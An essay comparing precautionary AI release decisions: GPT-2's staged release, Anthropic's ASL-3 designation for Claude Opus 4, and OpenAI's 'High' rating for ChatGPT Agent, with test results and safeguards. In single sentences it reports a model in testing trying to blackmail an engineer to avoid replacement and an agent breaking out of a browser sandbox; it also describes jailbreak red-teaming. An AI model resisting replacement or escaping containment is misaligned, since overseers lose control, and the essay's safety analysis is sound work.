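| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | The research paper and code for generating text |
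| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A first report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and older articles still use those figures. OpenAI also shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers, including groups at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism.

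### Who called it "too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Wired's headline called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". The next day, the Independent attributed the judgement to OpenAI itself in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). MIT Technology Review's launch-day headline, *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), was closer to what OpenAI had written.

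News outlets were still reporting in November that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to share. Slashdot took its headline, *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*, from The Verge. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, called one version of the phrase an "overwrought headline" and contrasted it with the "concerns about malicious applications" that OpenAI had actually expressed.

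According to The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it had meant only that it wasn't completely sure GPT-2 was safe, not that it knew the model was dangerous. Its worry was about text generators in general. That would now count as a precautionary designation, but headline writers presented it as a finding of danger.

OpenAI was partly to blame for this. Before the launch, it emailed selected journalists under an embargo, a routine way to make stories appear at the same time. According to The Next Web, half of the email was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models, which made the two easy to confuse. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had been given early access to the large model, while no researcher he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. A public debate needs publicity, but OpenAI said it wanted a discussion among AI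 researchers, and it gave them less to examine than it gave reporters.

### What OpenAI learned while it waited

Over the next nine months, OpenAI and its partners studied whether people believed the model's writing, whether software could detect it, and whether anyone was misusing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collects most of the results.

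Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its first paragraph or two. In their early work, a person chose the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the selected stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and around 75% for the two larger versions, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real article. Because of this selection, the figures reflect what a 
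patient propagandist could produce with GPT-2 rather than the model's usual output.

A second study automated the selection of stories and asked people to score them out of ten. OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Readers often noticed mistakes and explained them away because the story was plausible.

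The last increase in size added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because once the 774-million-parameter version is public, withholding the full model can prevent only the extra harm it would add. However, a developer could reach almost any level of ability through increases that each look small, so somebody also has to track the total.

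GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably. A simple detector identified output from the smallest version with 88% accuracy and from the largest with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. The detector that OpenAI published in November reached about 95%, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or better. For example, if a website received 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by GPT-2, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 495 posts by people. More than four in five of the posts it flagged would therefore be human-written. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a narrow collection of texts, made detection less accurate.

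OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people talking about abusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding and none had written code to do it. By mid-May they had mostly lost interest. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention after the launch. If they were right, the warning advertised GPT-2 to some of the people OpenAI least wanted to reach.

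In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But it could not see what criminal groups or governments were doing in private, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The Middlebury researchers had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The model then produced propaganda that was fairly consistent with each ideology.

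### Publicity, evidence and openness

Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused the company of using claims of danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, who works in the same field, accepted that OpenAI's staff might be genuinely worried but thought a stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion. He also found the decision puzzling. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how AI laboratories control access to their research, quotes him as writing that GPT-2 was "straight down the middle" of mainstream work on language. Lipton argued that other laboratories would soon match it, so withholding it would achieve little.

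Shevlane's interviews with OpenAI staff offer some evidence about motive. A senior member whom he calls Cameron remembered using the model in an airport around the turn of the year to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He was startled by how good the model had become, and colleagues were alarmed too when he posted samples for them. Some people had already told him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron was speaking after the event and had a reputation to defend, but if his account is accurate, the staff were worried before there was any press coverage.

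Cameron also said that withholding the model was "a symbolic thing". He expected rapid progress, and thought that laboratories needed to start changing their publication norms while it would "seem like a big joke" in order to be ready in five years, when it would matter. He and others had noticed a Google post that mentioned generating realistic long articles, and they wanted to shape the discussion before Google did. So OpenAI wanted attention, though apparently more for a new way of publishing research than for a product. It was a nonprofit at the time and had no text generator on sale, but it stood to gain recruits, and both the February and the November announcements mentioned that it was hiring.

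This is a reasonable answer to the charge of a stunt, and it is consistent with the word "experiment" in the original post. But if OpenAI held back GPT-2 partly for practice, outsiders could infer less from the decision about how dangerous the model was. A developer that wants to rehearse a precaution would do better to say that it is a rehearsal, clearly enough that headline writers notice.

Shevlane adds that researchers were so ready to hear boasting partly because credit in AI research goes to whoever does something new, and a staged release makes sense only for an ability that others do not already have. This makes it very hard for a laboratory to point out the risk without also seeming to claim credit. University researchers already resented industrial laboratories for marketing their papers so well, which probably made them more suspicious.

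The evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous also drew criticism. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang pointed out that OpenAI had chosen its best samples and a prompt about talking unicorns, where a reader might overlook nonsense. The unicorns seemed to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang thought none of the samples was good enough for a malicious person to use unedited. He later corrected himself because he had looked at the wrong page of unselected outputs, and the right ones were much closer in quality to the published stories.

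Others doubted that convincing fake text would do much harm. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argued in the Berkman Klein Center's *Could 'fake text' be the next global political threat?* (2019) that the most damaging fake news comes from extremists and trolls who exploit deep-seated hatreds, and that producing false text at scale would not affect most disinformation.

OpenAI's wish to try out a norm does little to answer the complaint about evidence, because a laboratory should not practise giving warnings on thin evidence. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has since accepted much of this criticism. He wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that OpenAI had compared synthetic news with real news, which helped, but had done no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

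Zhang also objected that secrecy would prevent researchers from checking and building on each other's work. He thought nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, but less honest laboratories might copy its practice. OpenAI had a partial reply. It had said at the outset that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and that it hoped only to limit their number at first and gain time for discussion. Its partnerships also let a few outsiders study the full model, but OpenAI chose the partners, and each had to negotiate terms with it. Zhang would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date, which OpenAI could have promised while still running its experiment.

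Zhang also argued more broadly, using Photoshop as his example, that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everybody knows what they can do, so the best protection is to publicise them. If he was right, the lurid headlines that annoyed so many researchers may have done more good than withholding the model did.

Opinion was divided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered comparisons with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the launch, made a case for releasing the model but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

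### Two students copy the model

In late August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a replica of it. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *OpenGPT-2* values the computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000. The replica scored about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

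The Brown graduate students said they released their model because so many others could build a similar one that withholding it would protect nobody, and because large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. Their dataset outlasted the model, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) describes how the chatbot boom brought it new attention.

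Others showed more restraint. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum* about the model, he admitted to several "rookie mistakes" in measuring its quality. The makers of Grover released it in stages, and the company Hugging Face withheld some of its models. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had released a full-sized version.

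Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something comparable to the full model. That is longer than sceptics had predicted in February, when one professor said a single person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. But Clark suspects the secrecy provoked some of the copying, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. By his rough calculation, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and perhaps $250 in 2024, so no laboratory could have kept the ability scarce for long.

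### The argument from harmlessness

OpenAI originally said that GPT-2 might be dangerous enough to justify holding it back. Critics of later warnings often argue that OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release, that it turned out to be harmless, and that developers who give such warnings now are therefore probably exaggerating too. The argument would still have some force if it began with OpenAI's actual, weaker claim.

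On the whole, GPT-2 did little harm, and the delay was probably not the reason. The Brown students' copy was available to anyone for more than two months before OpenAI released the full model, and OpenAI saw no significant move towards misuse in that time. Clark thinks every misuse on the 2019 list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems, years later, and less seriously than he had expected. Abuse grew when products like ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. He thinks the most disruptive use has been producing low-grade content for money, which was not on the list. After two years of giving developers access to GPT-3 and later models, OpenAI similarly wrote that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most".

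A pause of a few months seems sensible given what OpenAI knew in February 2019, even though the danger did not materialise. The model had surprised its own staff, misinformation on Facebook around two American elections was a fresh memory, and there was no data on how people would use a text generator this good. OpenAI could still publish the model after a delay, but it could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. The last two months are harder to justify, since a copy was already in circulation. OpenAI said it kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, a reason that concerns the norm of staged release more than GPT-2 itself.

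GPT-2's record is better evidence about forecasting. The people who built the model understood it as well as anyone and named the right kinds of misuse, but they were badly wrong about when the misuse would come and how much it would matter. Clark says the field has a poor record on both points. That is a reason to discount a developer's predictions about what strangers will do with a model, but a much weaker reason to doubt a developer that reports what its model has already done in a test, as OpenAI did when Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox.

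### How people cite GPT-2 now

Critics can quote OpenAI itself on this point. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company published in early 2025, describes GPT-2 as a case of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", an approach that made sense when OpenAI expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company on X of rewriting history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered exactly the gradual approach it now recommends. He denied that anyone had based the decision on the idea of a sudden leap to AGI, and recalled that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. He worried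 most about the burden of proof he saw in OpenAI's new account, under which a company keeps releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Shevlane's interviews support Brundage on the main point. Cameron expected fast progress but did not describe a leap, and the 2019 announcement does not mention one. OpenAI's newer account is right that its staff were partly practising for models more powerful than GPT-2. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned against concluding that OpenAI had merely looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

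Staged release has survived as a method. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommend it, but that it can easily fail. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

In April 2026, a user of the technology forum Hacker News posted a Slate article from 2019. The post, surprisetalk (2026), *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*, again attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI. One commenter wanted a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments", with GPT-2 at the top and the company's supposedly too scary image generator next. The same person complained of years of overhyping but said they used and loved Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

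Critics can also point out that Dario Amodei and Clark, who co-wrote the original GPT-2 announcement with five others, went on to help found Anthropic, which in 2026 withheld Claude Mythos Preview. A sceptic may think they were repeating a publicity tactic that had worked, while a defender may see a precaution they had already practised on a weaker model. In 2024, Clark asked whether he and others who made confident claims about the newest models were repeating the mistakes of five years earlier, but he left the question open.

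## Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards, for the first time. It put the model on sale that day, whereas OpenAI had held back most of GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) calls the activation a "precautionary, provisional action". The company could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, though it had not found that the model needed the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model launched alongside it, stayed under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

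### Why Anthropic acted without a finding

Anthropic seems to have settled on ASL-3 before it had the final test results. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 protections to suffice, but it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold. The company wanted the stronger protections in place before it needed them, and it expected their first version to need debugging.

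Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the risk in more alarming terms. He told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He was thinking of a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, who might now manage something far more destructive than a bomb. But Kaplan said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

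In its announcement, Anthropic presented ASL-3 as a choice, noting that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But once the final tests left it unclear whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, Anthropic's rule for such cases required it to activate ASL-3, hold the model back or change the policy. The designation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic wanted publicity, although Anthropic had written the rule and was the only judge of whether it had followed it.

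### What the tests found

The test closest to real misuse examined whether Claude could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

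Anthropic had judged that a model would add significant risk if it multiplied the control group's score by five or more, and that anything up to 2.8 was acceptable. The control group averaged 25%, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and participants with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Opus 4 therefore multiplied the control group's score by 2.53, which was below the 2.8 limit but, in Anthropic's view, too close to it to rule out the need for ASL-3. All the participants, with or without Claude, made critical mistakes in their plans.

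The trial was too small to settle the question. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If both averages were at the edges of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial could suggest that a model was safe enough, but it could not have shown that one was dangerous by the fivefold measure, because even a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control group's 25%.

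Other tests had mixed results. The most worrying came from two long virology tasks, in which Claude worked as an agent and had to get every part of a process right. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the need for ASL-3 and a score above 80% as showing that ASL-3 was needed. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task and 72% on the second, though both scoring methods gave it five attempts.

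| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial, uplift | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | Below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | Same as the first | Below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

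Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the 33 questions about biological weapons and fell far short of the threshold, although Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. A test of virology questions with images was no longer useful, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. Opus 4 reached human level on three of four sets of questions about laboratory work but was well below it on the fourth, which tested reading scientific figures.

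Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days trying to get dangerous help out of the models, a method called red-teaming. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but found that both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

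Anthropic left the question open because it didn't know how well any of this predicted what somebody could do in a laboratory. Its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model, and experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill mattered. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024. Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. Claude gave no measurable advantage, but everybody did surprisingly well, which suggested that lack of practice might be less of a barrier than many experts had thought. The trial was weak evidence for either conclusion because it was so small and the procedures were easy.

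Outsiders could check only part of this. Anthropic kept some thresholds and results secret because they were sensitive. The American and British government AI institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, but the system card's section on their work gives no results. No one could compare Opus 4 with its rivals on the main test, a human uplift trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and found that only Anthropic had run one. Opus 4 may have received a designation partly because Anthropic had looked harder for danger than other companies had, so the designation did not show that Opus 4 was more capable than their models.

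### What ASL-3 did

The main new protection against misuse was a set of "constitutional classifiers", separate language models that read what users send to Claude and what it writes back, and block dangerous material. To build them, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

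At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic mainly wanted to prevent "universal jailbreaks", which work reliably enough to extract help with a long project. It was not trying to block every isolated fact, or even every biological weapon. Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons could kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious".

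Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower monitoring to look for misuse after the event, and a programme that paid researchers to report universal jailbreaks. By launch, researchers had found one, and Anthropic had fixed it and paid $25,000 for it. When someone finds a jailbreak, the company can generate many similar attacks and train a classifier on them. It expected to strengthen its defences within days or weeks, depending on the threat.

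ASL-3 also included more than 100 new security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and their access expired automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would have to move a conspicuous amount of data or take a long time, giving the company a chance to notice. The controls were meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not governments that specifically targeted Anthropic.

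### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic spent money and effort on ASL-3, but it published few figures. It described the extra computing as "moderate" and said 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, just inside the 5–10% range its standard anticipated. It did not say how much of that staffing was new.

Anthropic also accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate work, but expected this to affect only a narrow range of requests. In its tests, Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.45% for Sonnet 3.7. Those figures seem to come from tests without the new classifiers, so they don't show how often the classifiers would block a biologist's legitimate work. The benefit is clearer, because when Anthropic repeated its prohibited biology requests with ASL-3 switched on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

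Under CSET's classification of costly signals, the security work was mostly a sunk cost, while the classifiers were an installment cost that Anthropic would pay for as long as it sold the model. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect its most valuable product from theft. It charged the same for Opus 4 as for earlier Opus models, and it did not give up sales by withholding the model. Kaplan told Perrigo that "we really don't want to impact customers". Anthropic paid more than a company would for an empty warning, but with annualised revenue of more than $2 billion, it probably did not pay enough to rule out publicity as a motive.

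Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4 complicates the view that it was acting out of caution. On both virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored in the middle range, where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. In the planning trial, the company had tested an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one it released. It still concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, mainly because Deloitte's testers had found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and because its uplift was well below that of Opus 4. That conclusion is defensible. But Sonnet 4 was the model Anthropic gave to free users, and running classifiers on all that traffic would presumably have been expensive. There is no evidence that cost affected the decision, though an outsider would find it hard to tell if it had.

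### How Anthropic publicised the designation

Anthropic barely mentioned ASL-3 in its main sales material. The launch post called Opus 4 "the world's best coding model" and cited praise for its performance from Cursor, Replit, Block, Rakuten and Cognition. ASL-3 appeared once, in a clause near the end about testing and safety, with no mention of its connection to weapons. Anthropic explained the designation in a separate announcement and two technical documents.

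Anthropic was much more active with the press. Kaplan had spoken to TIME earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finalising the safeguards, so it had evidently planned for coverage of them. Lovely (2025) noted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that TIME published its exclusive before the launch, then took it down until Anthropic released the model. Kaplan's remark about synthesising something like COVID was far more vivid than anything in the launch post.

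The best evidence for the advertising reading is a post on X by Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that the model was "so strong that we had to turn on additional safety mitigations" (Axios, *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). Leike turned doubt about one dangerous ability into evidence of general strength, the inference that critics say these warnings encourage. The inference was also unreliable. Sonnet 4, which did not have the designation, was very slightly better at coding, the task Anthropic was promoting most heavily. It scored 72.7% on SWE-bench, the coding benchmark that Anthropic put first in its launch post, while Opus 4 scored 72.5%.

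Other staff were more restrained. *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (Goldman and Nolan, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said the company had chosen ASL-3 proactively, but the company did not say what had triggered the decision. A company trying to frighten customers into buying would probably have prepared a better explanation. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform product, told the same reporters that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top" in which it pressed other laboratories to improve AI safely. His account fits a different kind of advertising, in which the company uses ASL-3 to promote itself as responsible, whether or not readers believe the model is unusually powerful.

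Headline writers treated the designation differently. Fortune's headline was about Anthropic's valuation and its lead over OpenAI and Google, while Axios's was about coding. Techzim's headline, *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), covered both the model's abilities and its new safety level. On the trade site TechRepublic, Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025) presented the safeguards as routine good practice. The Stack's headline mentioned both bioweapons and blackmail, the latter because in one test Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

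Most of the articles were more careful than the coverage of GPT-2. NBC DFW, for example, reported that Anthropic was taking a precaution and had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Reporters probably included this caveat because Anthropic had put it in every detailed account of the decision and Kaplan had repeated it to TIME.

### The charge that Anthropic was loosening its promises

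Some critics instead complained that Anthropic was not cautious enough. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, the company changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect model weights against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a "minor revision". Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

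Critics on AI safety forums doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access. They also pointed out that hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. They suspected that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. Anthropic argued that theft contributed little to the risk of amateurs making weapons. The critics answered that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread.

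Requiring a second person's approval partly addresses the concern about hijacked accounts, since a hacker with one employee's account could not get at the weights alone. It does not explain the timing of the revision. A company can reasonably revise a requirement if it learns while preparing safeguards that the requirement is impractical or unnecessary. But a revision made a week before the rule first applies leaves outsiders no time to object, and they cannot tell whether the company has learned something or is short of time. No public evidence shows that Anthropic broke the earlier rule.

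The other dispute was about ASL-4, the next level up. In September 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely, a freelance journalist, argued that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without defining ASL-4, and had dropped the promise without clearly announcing it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board had to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

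After Lovely published the article, Anthropic added, correctly, that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. In March 2025 it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and it tested Opus 4 against this before ruling out ASL-4. One critic who had accused Anthropic of leaving ASL-4 undefined withdrew the charge and apologised. But Lovely made a narrower complaint, which seems fair. He noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close, and that the new policy did not set these out in the same detail.

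A reader of Lovely's article asked whether Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3 at all if it had activated ASL-3 only as a precaution. A precautionary designation lets a company take credit for strict safeguards while leaving it unclear whether it must now keep the promises it tied to that threshold. Companies could avoid this ambiguity by stating in their policies that a precautionary designation triggers the same obligations as a confirmed one.

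These disputes make it less likely that ASL-3 was mainly a publicity exercise. A company that saw the standard only as advertising would have had little reason to narrow its security requirements a week before using it and risk the criticism Anthropic received. The change makes more sense if ASL-3 was a real burden that Anthropic was trying to make manageable in time for a launch. If so, Anthropic's caution had limits, and the company could adjust them itself.

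### What happened to the designation

Anthropic had said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. In September 2025, it still called the decision precautionary, so after more than three months it had neither confirmed the danger nor withdrawn the designation. By then it was applying the classifiers to every model in the Opus 4 family and no others.

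Anthropic was also helping to pay for a larger laboratory study, organised with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers planned to test whether AI could help people without expertise do expert-level laboratory work, which the planning trial could not show. Anthropic acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it counted the development of the ASL-3 safeguards as a success. It also said it had not solved the problem of telling when a model has crossed a threshold.

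## ChatGPT Agent and the first "High" designations

Eight weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar announcement. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long jobs such as researching a subject and turning the results into slides. OpenAI said it would treat Agent as High in biological and chemical capability, the first time it had given a product that level for biological risk. High means that a product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that Agent could do this.

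OpenAI published Agent's test results alongside those of o3, a model it had released that April and rated below High. It rated Agent High even though the two models scored about the same on most of the tests.

### A month's notice

In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. It promised not to release such a model until it was confident about the safeguards, even if that disappointed users. It had already put early versions of those safeguards on o3 and used the experience to fix problems in its human review of suspicious accounts.

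Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He worried about novices copying known threats and did not think AI could yet invent new ones. He also said safeguards that worked 99% of the time would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed "near perfection".

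The notice gave biosecurity experts some time to prepare, and it made a launch without safeguards harder for OpenAI to defend. OpenAI was also telling the public that stronger models were coming, which no outsider could check at the time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios that the growing power of the best models showed why the United States should lead the building of AI infrastructure worldwide. The notice was useful for lobbying, though Lehane would probably have made the same argument without it.

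### How Agent compared with o3

OpenAI ran most of its biological tests on a version of Agent that it had trained not to refuse. The table compares the results with those for o3.

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the five stages of making a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage | No figure |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | No higher than earlier models | Above 40% | Average 40% |
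| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models, but below 42% | Lower than Agent | Median 42%, consensus 54% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% |
| 15 hard virology questions, chosen because o3 usually failed them | Failed | Failed | At least one expert got each right |
| 10 World-Class Biology questions, chosen the same way | 4 right | 1.5 right on average | No figure |

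In April, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 43% on the protocol test, just above the median expert, and did not rate the model High. It later removed more results where the model might have found the answer online, and o3's score fell. In July, OpenAI made its first High designation even though every model's score was by then below the median expert's.

Eight people from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, ran the last two tests in the table. They judged that Agent performed at "roughly the o3-level" on tasks that did not require combining many sources, and better on tasks that did. The clearest improvement was on World-Class Biology, a set of ten problems that very few scientists can answer. If Agent were no better than o3 and had one try at each problem, it would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. The improvement is therefore probably real, but ten hand-picked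 problems cannot show how large it was. Agent did worse than o3 on two other sets, apparently because the product changed during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of thought.

The experts' impressions were more worrying than the scores. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help, and found that Agent was better than earlier models at combining background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in one request. Seven other specialists used it for three to five hours each and gave it about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. But they expected it to help mainly people who already had laboratory experience, and it made mistakes that could set those people back by months. OpenAI defines High by the help a model gives to novices, so the experts' impressions were evidence both for and against the designation.

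OpenAI ran a trial with novices but left the safeguards on. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax or the poison abrin, one quiz with Agent and one without any AI model. On abrin they averaged 50.5% with Agent and 44.7% without it, and on anthrax they averaged 36.9% with Agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that Agent had no large effect. That is reassuring about the product, but it is little evidence of what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its own trial of Opus 4, so its result is more useful for judging a designation.

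### Why the label changed

A threshold turns gradual improvement into a sudden change of label, so the High designation did not mean that Agent knew much more biology than o3. Suppose that the danger level is 60 points on some scale, that tests can be wrong by five points either way, and that a developer designates every model that might have reached 60. A model that scores 54 gets no designation and one that scores 56 does, though they differ by only two points. A model that scores 90 gets the same designation as the one that scores 56, despite scoring 34 points higher.

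OpenAI wrote that its earlier models were "already on the cusp" of High, and that recent improvements might look minor individually but could together push a model over the threshold. This is a better way to judge small steps than the one OpenAI had used for GPT-2, but it does not explain why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and Agent.

Agent's tools may be part of the answer. It could search, read and compare many sources and run code in a single session, which is useful for the long research that most of OpenAI's question sets did not test. In one SecureBio exercise, on obtaining a pathogen, Agent partly succeeded and avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. But the tools were more an improvement than a novelty. OpenAI already had a product called Deep Research that could work through many sources, and in several of the tests it compared Agent with a version of o3 that could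 browse the web.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may also have given the experts' impressions more weight than the scores, as its rules allow. That would be reasonable, because an experienced virologist may notice a danger that a quiz misses. Outsiders cannot tell how much those impressions mattered, since OpenAI published the group's conclusion but not its discussion.

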